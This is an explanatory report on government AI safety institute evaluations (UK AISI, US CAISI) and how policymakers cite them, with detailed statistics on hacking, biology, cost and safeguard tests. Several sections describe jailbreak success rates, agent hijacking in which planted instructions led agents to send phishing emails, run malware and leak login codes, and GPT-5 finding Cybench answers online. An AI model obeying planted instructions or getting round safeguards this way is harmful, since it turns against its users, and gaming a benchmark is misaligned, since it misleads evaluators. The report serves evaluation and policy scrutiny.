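# Government AI safety institute evaluations as evidence in policy documents

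## The two institutes and the ways officials use their findings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They look mainly for abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and they also try to defeat the safeguards that developers build into their models. Some results stay inside government. Ministers, agencies and legislators cite the public ones in letters, statements, bills and press releases, sometimes as the reason for a decision and sometimes to support one they had already made. To tell these uses apart, readers need to know what the two bodies are, what they can require of anyone, and what a test result looks like.

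### The British institute

AISI grew out of a temporary team, called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced on 26 October 2023 that a permanent AI Safety Institute would replace the team. He launched the institute on 2 November, at the end of an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), that the institute's mission was to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity. In the foreword to the founding policy paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment".

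The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no separate legal existence. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's safety research and evaluations went to the new body, while the search for uses of AI in public services stayed with the department's policy staff. So the people who test the models are separate, at least on the organisation chart, from the people whose job is to get government using them. Buckley (2024) reported in *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* that by February 2024 the institute had settled on three functions: evaluating models, doing basic safety research, and exchanging information with others.

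Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, announced the present name in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. How much this changed is debatable, since Kyle's written statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), described these as the priorities the team had "always focussed on". But the institute did gain a new criminal misuse team working with the Home Office and a new instruction to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed.

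### The American body

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 (Expansión, *Trump impone el "filtro" del gobierno*, 2026). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (ARI, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025).

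The American change went further than the British one. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the testing of cyber, biological and chemical risks, and made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. It also told CAISI to assess "adversary" AI systems, including possible hidden backdoors and foreign influence, and to judge the state of international competition. CAISI's last listed task is to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and to help secure American dominance of AI standards. A laboratory can measure honestly under such instructions, but because they include taking a side, a reader may reasonably want to see the method behind an unflattering evaluation of a Chinese model before relying on its main finding.

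The US institute's name changed again after President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 telling departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The law firm Wiley's alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), notes that the order did not change existing statutes. By 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page is almost word for word the one from 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

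The center's place in government has become less clear than its duties. It formally remains part of NIST. CNA, citing a report by The Information, wrote that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. The center had no permanent director at the time, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

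### Access without authority

Neither body can order a company to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements with developers. The most useful thing a developer grants is early access, which allows a pre-deployment test, an evaluation done before the public can use the model. CAISI announced three such agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In that announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026), it reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, the protections meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, so that evaluators can see what the model can do once someone has bypassed them.

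An institute can lose access that a company has granted. For part of 2026 the Trump administration barred testers outside the United States from new American models, and AISI had resumed testing them by October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Institutes can test open-weight models without asking their makers, however, because anyone can download the parameters and run them.

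Neither institute can approve or ban a model, and AISI has never been a regulator. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he did not require them to accept it. A few weeks earlier, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had complained in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the government's latest plans included no new regulatory powers and no obligations on developers.

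In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the outcome to a contest among the president's advisers and judges that the evaluations had little influence on it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, was arguing for a stronger CAISI, so it had a reason to stress the agency's weakness. Regardless of Transformer's sources, no statute sets out CAISI's role. A bill before the House Science Committee (2026) in June would have put it into law, inside NIST and under yet another name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

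### Money and staff

The British institute is much larger than the American one. The government's June 2025 Spending Review gave it £240 million over several years (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*), so the sum is not directly comparable with an annual American figure. An opinion article, Mint's *AI oversight*, puts the British institute's yearly budget at about £66 million. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not give the period over which AISI will receive it.

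CAISI gets $10 million a year from Congress. Published comparisons of its funding with AISI's differ. Transformer wrote in the second half of 2026 that AISI had almost six times as much, while the Associated Press put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British. The difference seems to come from a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer counted half of it, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million for 2026. At $1.30 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, or 5.7 times the larger CAISI figure and 8.6 times the smaller.

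Staff figures are less well documented. The AI Security Institute claims over 100 technical staff on its website, but the figure is undated. Transformer reports that it has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The same article rates CAISI's few people among the strongest technical talent in Washington, so CAISI's headcount is a better guide to how many models it can test than to how well it tests them.

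### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. The result is usually a number, and officials need two other pieces of information before they can do much with it.

In an invented example, evaluators write 100 hacking exercises, each with an answer that a program can check, and a new model solves 62% of them. An official can learn very little from that figure alone, because the exercises might be easy. So the evaluators run the same exercises on an older model that people have been using for a year, and it solves 50%. They can then report that the new model scored 12 percentage points higher.

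The remaining companion is a margin of error. Another 100 exercises of the same kind would have produced slightly different counts. For a success rate p on n exercises, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

which comes to about 9.5 points for the new model and 9.8 for the old one. The margin on the gap between them combines the two: √(9.5² + 9.8²), or about 13.7 points. The true gap could therefore lie anywhere from roughly −2 to +26, and the test has not shown that the new model is better at all. Had the evaluators used 400 exercises and found the same two rates, every margin would halve. The gap would then run from about 5 to 19 points, and the claim would stand. (Both models attempt the same exercises, so evaluators can also compare them one exercise at a time, which usually narrows the margin further.)

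The margin of error covers only chance variation. It does not measure how closely the exercises resemble real break-ins, or whether the evaluators tried hard enough to get the model's best performance, so a 62% success rate on the exercises does not mean a 62% chance of success in a real break-in.

Published evaluations such as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) report their main results by comparing models. The assessment found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The summary by NIST (2026) includes a chart with 95% intervals, on a scale where 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. On that scale, a model that solves 62% of exercises would score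 about 85 points higher than one that solves 50%, if all the exercises were equally hard.

Since GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, officials can express the comparison as a lag of about six months behind American models overall and about four months in cyber. AISI reports some of its own results this way. A lag in months is easy to repeat in a speech, usually without the task set or the margin of error.

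Tests of safeguards count the attacks that succeed. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Agent hijacking means planting instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent act against its user. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust to both than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, but added that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

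### Three kinds of use

The terms for how officials use such results come from research on social science in government. Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, distinguished seven meanings of "using" research in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). Other scholars in the field use a list of three, each with a counterpart in hers.

Instrumental use means that a finding changes or settles a particular decision. Weiss called this the problem-solving model and thought that people who expected it to be common were far too optimistic. A ministry that postpones installing the invented AI model in its offices because of the 400-exercise result is using the finding instrumentally.

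Conceptual use means that a finding changes how officials understand a problem without settling any decision. The ministry's staff might read several such results over a year and come to see AI-assisted hacking as a present danger rather than a distant one. Weiss called this enlightenment and observed that policymakers can rarely name the study that changed their minds.

Symbolic use means that officials cite a finding, or the institute itself, to support a position they already hold. For example, a minister might decide on a cyber-defence fund in the spring and then quote the 12-point gap when launching it in the autumn. Weiss did not think symbolic use improper in itself, so long as nobody distorts the research and all sides have access to it. She also described a tactical variety, in which officials point out that research is under way and its content hardly matters.

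Documents rarely carry a label saying which of these took place, but three questions go a long way.

- **Did the citation come before the decision?** If the finding first appears in the paperwork after officials had announced their choice, the document is evidence of justification. A private briefing may have come earlier, but then something other than the citation has to show it.
- **Does the document name a result, or only the institute?** "AISI found that the model completed a given task" can inform a choice. "We have a world-leading institute" cannot, whatever it does for the speaker's case.
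- **Would the decision have differed without the finding?** Good evidence includes an earlier draft with a different choice in it, a threshold that officials had fixed in advance, or a participant's account of the meeting.

A use is instrumental if the answer to all three questions is yes. It is conceptual if the document names a result and describes the problem differently from earlier documents, but no decision depended on the result. A citation is symbolic if it was added after the decision, or if it names only the institute to support a settled position. If the record doesn't show whether the decision would have been different without the result, it is safer to claim no more than conceptual use.

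Kyle's letter about the renaming is a good test of the rule. He described "a clear upward trend" in capabilities relevant to national security over the previous 18 months, which sounds like an institute finding, but he named no test, gave no number, and wrote ten days after the announcement. Tests may well have influenced the renaming, but the letter is not evidence that they did. The Treasury's release on the £120 million praises AISI's testing and research but cites no result, so it is evidence only of the institute's standing with ministers. The Mythos decision fails the rule for a different reason. CAISI's test apparently preceded the block, so the timing fits instrumental use, and the only evidence against such use is Transformer's account of who prevailed.

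Even careful reading cannot remove the rule's bias. Ministers can easily cite an institute, so published documents contain plenty of symbolic use. An official who drops a plan after a confidential briefing may leave no record, and most of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations were not public even before the administration halted its reports in mid-2026. Counting citations will therefore tend to understate the instrumental use of government findings, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

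## The joint pre-deployment tests of 2024

In late 2024 AISI and CAISI (then called the US AI Safety Institute) published two long technical reports on models they had tested before release. On 19 November US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported on OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, and their scores are only of historical interest. But the reports describe the institutes' method in detail, and they show how little an official can do with a careful evaluation that includes no threshold.

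### Access and method

Anthropic and OpenAI each gave the institutes a limited period of access before release, but neither report gives the length of that period. The institutes shared their initial findings with the companies before the models came out and published results afterwards. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, four weeks before the institutes published their report on it. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and UK AISI posted the results on its website on 18 December. The published reports therefore cannot have influenced either release. The private briefings might have, but the institutes do not mention any changes the developers made because of them.

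Each institute ran its own tests and compared findings with the other. They tested the new model alongside older, publicly available ones: the June 2024 version of Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. For the o1 report, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison.

Many of the tests treat the model as an agent. The evaluators' software sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a command. The software runs the command in an isolated virtual environment, sends back the output, and repeats this until the model solves the task or reaches a limit (100 messages in CAISI's hacking tests). Before the full run, staff tried the set-up on practice tasks, read the transcripts and fixed whatever was causing the model problems.

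o1 needed more fixing than Sonnet. The early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so staff adjusted the prompts and added ways to recover from errors. Some of the trouble may have remained. In one group of AISI tasks, where the model has to cope with tools that may be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%. The institutes warned that a version of o1 better tuned for tools might score higher on many of the tests.

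### The scores and their margins

CAISI's hacking test was Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional-level competitions, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. Each model got ten attempts per challenge, and CAISI counted one success as enough because a user can often tell whether an attempt worked and try again. AISI used 47 challenges and kept 32 of them private so that they were less likely to have appeared in training data. Its experts graded the challenges by the skill they require. "Technical non-expert" means someone like a software engineer with little security knowledge, and "apprentice" means someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

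CAISI tested AI development ability with MLAgentBench, in which the model has to improve a machine-learning program. A score of 0% matches the unimproved program and 100% matches the best human result. AISI ran its own software and reasoning tasks and reported the success rate per attempt.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
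| Hacking, non-expert level | AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| MLAgentBench | CAISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of these gaps amount to very few tasks. On Cybench, Sonnet solved 13 challenges (32.5%) and the older model solved 14 (35%). At apprentice level, Sonnet completed five of 14 tasks (36%) and its predecessor completed four (29%).

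The largest gain over an older model in the hacking tests is o1's ten points on Cybench. The error bars in both reports show one standard error, about half of a 95% margin. For Cybench, US AISI and UK AISI report a standard error of 8 points for o1 and 7.6 for the best older models, so the 95% margin on the gap is about 22 points either way. Comparing the models challenge by challenge is fairer. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus four that the upgraded Sonnet did not. If the two models were equally able, all four differences would still favor the same model about one time in eight, so the result is suggestive but falls short of the usual one-in-twenty standard.

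Scores for the same model also changed between the reports. The upgraded Sonnet got 36% on AISI's apprentice tasks in November and 46% in December. Its average on MLAgentBench fell from 57% to 49% after CAISI changed the number of attempts and the message limit. The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's apprentice-level score, which is 46% in the summary, equal to Sonnet's, and 36% in the results section. No whole number of successes out of the 13 tasks listed in that section comes to 36%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

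Officials who read only the summary page, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, would have seen that Sonnet solved 32.5% of CAISI's challenges, but not that it had ten attempts at each. On a single attempt, it solved 26.5% on average. The page gives no margins of error, only a warning that smaller differences might fall within them.

### Biology

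Only CAISI published biology results, as AISI withheld its own from both reports without giving a reason. CAISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, and compared the models with PhD-level experts whose answers the test's creators had collected. Sonnet did significantly worse than the experts on cloning DNA, troubleshooting lab protocols and reading figures. It matched them on tables and, with software tools, did slightly better on DNA and protein sequences. o1 matched the experts on tables and seemed weaker on the other four sets, although it caught up on cloning when CAISI took its most frequent answer over 20 tries.

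CAISI also rewrote some of the sequence questions so that the models had to produce an answer instead of picking one, and scores generally dropped. This suggests that multiple-choice scores overstate the models' abilities. More importantly, CAISI tested ordinary research skills, not knowledge of biological weapons, and it wrote that it was still uncertain how o1's abilities might translate into real-world risk.

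### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. CAISI gave the model harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and had a version of Sonnet without refusals grade the answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (expert help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers scored 1. With any of the four jailbreaks CAISI reported on, at least half scored 4 or 5, a difference so large that margins of error hardly matter. The scores are approximate because CAISI had tuned the grader to agree with staff on 50 answers, which staff had marked by hand without a written rubric.

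AISI reused a jailbreak it had written for the June version of Sonnet. The upgraded model complied with 77.8% of the HarmBench requests in a single attempt, compared with 98.7% for the June version, but it complied with 97.8% within five attempts. AISI graded whether the model complied with these requests and did not check that its answers were correct. The jailbreak had little effect on the model's capability, as Sonnet scored 60.6% on a hard science exam without it and 60.1% with it. In a separate test of harmful tasks for agents, a simple template raised the share Sonnet complied with from 12.9% to 84.4%. US AISI and UK AISI reported AISI's conclusion that these safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker, and added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other public systems.

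### Why the reports gave few grounds for a decision

An official who wanted to know in November 2024 whether Sonnet's release should worry the government would have found a warning on the report's first page. The institutes told readers not to take the results as a sign of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. They called the findings preliminary and the assessment partial, and wrote that judging the risk would require considering many factors they had not tested. They also wrote that their comparisons between models "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities", although comparisons make up most of the results.

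The official needed a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which someone would have to act. AISI's difficulty scale, which runs from no skill to that of a well-resourced nation state, could have provided one. But neither institute said at what level a model would be too dangerous to release. They also could not have tested for a high level, because most of the tasks were at the non-expert and apprentice levels and none reached the two nation-state levels.

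Comparing a model only with older ones has a reasonable defence, because delaying a new model achieves little if people can already use one that hacks equally well. The institutes gave the availability of similar models as a reason for including them in the comparison. On this view, the Sonnet results are a mild argument for leaving the release alone. But the same argument applies to every later release if each model is only slightly better than the last, so ability could rise a lot over a series of reassuring comparisons. A fixed threshold would catch that rise.

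The jailbreak finding was much firmer, but it didn't point to a decision about Sonnet because other public models had the same weakness. Its natural use was conceptual, in that an official who took it seriously would no longer assume that a developer's safeguards could stop someone determined to get past them.

### Who cited them, and for what

According to Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the work as the first joint government test of its kind and spoke about the voluntary arrangement with the companies and the aim of making AI safe without slowing it down. This is symbolic use, because the point of the announcement was that the test existed. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* also mentions the test as part of the company's work with outside experts.

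*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, a group that campaigned for AI safety rules, used actual findings from the tests. It argued that the Sonnet results on biology and safeguards raised "alarming questions" and showed how important the institute's work was. The safeguard results can support that argument, but the biology results are weaker support because Sonnet beat the experts on only one of the five question sets, and only with tools.

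The business magazine Raconteur wrongly reported that o1 did worse than GPT-4o at general reasoning and coding. CAISI had found nearly the opposite on its AI development tasks, where o1 averaged 48% and GPT-4o 24%.

Some government bodies learned from the tests by taking part in them, which would have left no citation. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts for CAISI and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, helped AISI write its test requests about crime.

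### The Kimi K3 test of 2026

In autumn 2024, the two institutes and their Singaporean counterpart also ran three benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. NIST explained that the purpose was to learn how to test together, not to produce new results. CAISI then evaluated Chinese models such as DeepSeek's on its own. The next joint evaluation on NIST's news pages, in July 2026, covered Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

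Unlike the 2024 reports, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release, a few days before Moonshot was due to make the parameters downloadable. It also covers only hacking, pools the two institutes' results instead of reporting separate tests, and gives 95% intervals.

The gaps were also far larger. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model, scored 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

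The institutes also used a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack or defence skills. The attack in this one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. This conclusion is more useful to an official than a ranking because it describes what the model can do without comparing it to others. The institutes qualified it by noting that the range has no active defenders, that attackers face no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the designers built in a route to the end. The estimate of overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone, so its uncertainty interval was wider than those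 for other models.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire cited this assessment to put Kimi K3 about six months behind American models in hacking. The assessment's text, as updated on 12 August, gives no figure in months, so he may have taken it from the trend chart. On 13 August Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards had not stopped it from helping with attacks in a letter to the Commerce Department. He wanted CAISI to keep studying how Chinese models might manipulate content, which the Kimi test had not covered. The Decoder read the results as support for the White House science adviser's claim that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, though the institutes had not tested that claim.

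### What has overtaken the 2024 results

The 2024 reports describe models with modest hacking skills. Sonnet failed all eight of AISI's attack-planning and execution tasks at apprentice level or above. By July 2026, four publicly released models had completed the 32-step attack, not counting Kimi K3. AISI now publishes cyber evaluations of single models, such as those of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, as well as trends across many models.

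Later tests have also undercut CAISI's suggestion in November 2024 that a longer message allowance would add little. CAISI had found that cutting Sonnet's allowance from 100 messages to 50 lowered its Cybench success rate by less than one percentage point. A month later, o1 was still solving challenges at the point where the other models had levelled off. In 2026 UK AISI reported that evaluators need to give recent models large allowances to see what they can do in hacking, and that raising the limits changes how fast progress appears to be. The Kimi K3 test allowed 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt.

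## What the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation measured

CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek, a Chinese company, to test its open-weight models. It published the results on 30 September 2025 in a report that *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (Mireles, 2025) describes as 69 pages long. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate the most capable Chinese models and publish what it found.

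CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1, the strongest of the three. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Opus 4, and one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks (sets of test tasks), some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six covered security and political content.

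DeepSeek released V3.2, which CAISI had not tested, in the same week that the evaluation was published, as Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the evaluators cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested. The Commerce Secretary said in the press release that American AI "dominates", without mentioning these limits.

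### Performance

NIST reported that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in hacking and software engineering. CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The results it published in December include the earlier models' scores on eight of the 13 performance benchmarks. In the table below, "best American model" means the better of GPT-5 and Opus 4 on each benchmark.

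| Benchmark | Task | Best American model | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 73.5% (GPT-5) | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real bugs | 66.7% (Opus 4) | 42.6% | 54.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic multiple choice | 90.2% (Opus 4) | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| MMMLU | Academic questions in many languages | 87.7% (GPT-5) | 77.7% | 82.2% |
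| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 86.9% (GPT-5) | 71.2% | 79.3% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.8% (GPT-5) | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 91.9% (GPT-5) | 72.9% | 77.6% |

The gap is around 30 points on the hacking tests and about one point on MMLU-Pro. The results also depend heavily on which American model is used for comparison. V3.1 did better than Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks, losing only on the two hacking tests. So for a company that wanted a model it could download and run itself, DeepSeek's was stronger on most of these tests.

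The finding that GPT-5 is better at hacking than V3.1 is well supported. Cybench has only 40 challenges, so by the formula in the first section, the 33.5-point gap between the two models has a margin of error of about 20 points, which puts the true gap between about 13 and 54 points. That range is wide but well above zero. In a review of transcripts, NIST found three cases in which GPT-5 had solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online. If all three were counted as failures, GPT-5 would still lead by about 26 points.

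NIST's claim that the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks" in hacking and software engineering is harder to interpret because the release does not specify whether 20% means percentage points or a relative increase. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4 scored 12 percentage points higher and fixed 22% more bugs. CAISI also used a second software benchmark, Breakpoint, and the scores on it may resolve the ambiguity.

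The gap may change over time. In the same table, R1 solved 16.7% of Cybench and 25.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and V3.1, which DeepSeek released seven months later, more than doubled both scores.

### Cost

DeepSeek was known for being cheap, but NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 performance benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5-mini. Developers charge by the token, and more for output than for input, so a model with lower prices can still cost more if it uses more tokens to reach an answer.

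The price-tracking site Price Per Token gives list prices of $0.21 per million input tokens and $0.79 per million output tokens for V3.1 Terminus, a slightly later version than the one CAISI tested. GPT-5-mini is listed at $0.25 and $2.00. CAISI may have used other prices, and the token counts that follow are invented, but they show how the result can come about.

Suppose GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek each work as an agent to fix the same bug. At every step, the agent reads the whole conversation so far, which grows by 2,000 tokens each time, and writes 500 tokens. GPT-5-mini needs 20 steps and DeepSeek needs 30.

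- **GPT-5-mini** reads 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 40,000 = 420,000 tokens, which cost 10.5 cents, and writes 10,000, which cost 2 cents. The total is 12.5 cents.
- **DeepSeek** reads 930,000 tokens, which cost 19.5 cents, and writes 15,000, which cost 1.2 cents. The total is 20.7 cents.

GPT-5-mini costs about 40% less overall, even though both of its prices are higher. DeepSeek took only 50% more steps but read more than twice as much, because it had to reread a longer conversation at each extra step. Failed attempts widen the difference. If DeepSeek solved the bug only half the time, each solved bug would cost 41 cents.

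Some outside evidence suggests that GPT-5-mini was cheap to run. SWE-bench (2025), the team behind the bug-fixing benchmark, wrote that anyone could repeat its GPT-5-mini run for $18, which is under 4 cents a problem if the run covered all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. This figure doesn't show what V3.1 would have cost on the same problems.

The weak point of CAISI's finding is the choice of model. NIST wrote in a heading that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but the 35% figure is for GPT-5-mini alone. The result also changed with newer models. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This is probably partly because developers charge less for text a model has already read. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million new tokens and about 1.5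 cents per million repeated ones, so the rereading in the example above would have cost very little.

CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini for the comparison because it was the only American model that was neither significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks nor significantly more expensive per token. That rule allows a fair comparison between cheap models but excludes the expensive ones that many customers use. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) instead compared V4 Pro with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, because the two scored similarly on AISI's short hacking tasks. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro cost $0.28. A minister could therefore give very different impressions of DeepSeek's prices depending on which institute they quoted.

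### Hijacking and jailbreaking

To test for agent hijacking, evaluators give an agent an ordinary job, such as handling a user's email, and count how often it follows instructions planted in the material it reads. NIST had earlier described this method using AgentDojo, a public framework from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, chat and banking environments.

According to NIST, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

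A ratio like this depends heavily on the smaller number. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives one of the underlying results: a DeepSeek R1 model tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, and the American models did so in 4%. That is about nine times as often, but it would have been about 12 times if the American figure had been 3%. The gap in percentage points is large either way, and it is a better guide than the ratio for someone deciding whether to let an agent read their email. American models are vulnerable too, since participants in a later public competition that NIST described hijacked every frontier model at least once.

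CAISI sent the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of the requests and the American reference models to 8%. The release does not give the number of requests, but a gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result does depend on the jailbreak. Developers can train a model to resist a well-known technique, so the 8% does not show how the American models would do against a new one. A year earlier, AISI's own jailbreak had got the upgraded Sonnet to comply with 77.8% of harmful requests on a single attempt. Cisco's outside test of R1 used a program that searched for jailbreaks automatically instead of one fixed technique.

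The 94% and 8% figures measure how well a model resists someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet. Such attackers are a realistic threat, and the finding is useful to a business that plans to offer R1-0528 to customers. It is less relevant to stopping capable attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals altogether.

### Political narratives

CAISI asked the models politically sensitive questions and checked their answers for Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives that it judged inaccurate or misleading. CAISI later described the score as the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model's answers agree with. If evaluators listed ten talking points for a question and the answer agreed with one, the model would score 10% on that question.

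The press release reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such narratives as the American ones. The underlying percentages are small. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese in one dataset, while the American models agreed with 2 to 3%. In English, V3.1's rate was about twice that of the American models.

These scores also depend on what the evaluator includes in the test. CAISI added questions and talking points before it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, and on the new set Kimi K2 Thinking and R1-0528 each agreed with about 26% of talking points in Chinese. CAISI warned readers not to compare the new scores with those in the DeepSeek report. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 7% in English and lower in Spanish and Arabic, so the language of the question mattered more than many headlines suggested. CAISI's page on V4 Pro has no results of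 this kind.

### Adoption

The last part of the evaluation measured how much the models were used. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. R1 came out that month, so the count started from a low base. Ticong adds that developers sent 97.5 million queries to V3.1 in four weeks through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. That was about 25% more than an American open-weight model received in its first month.

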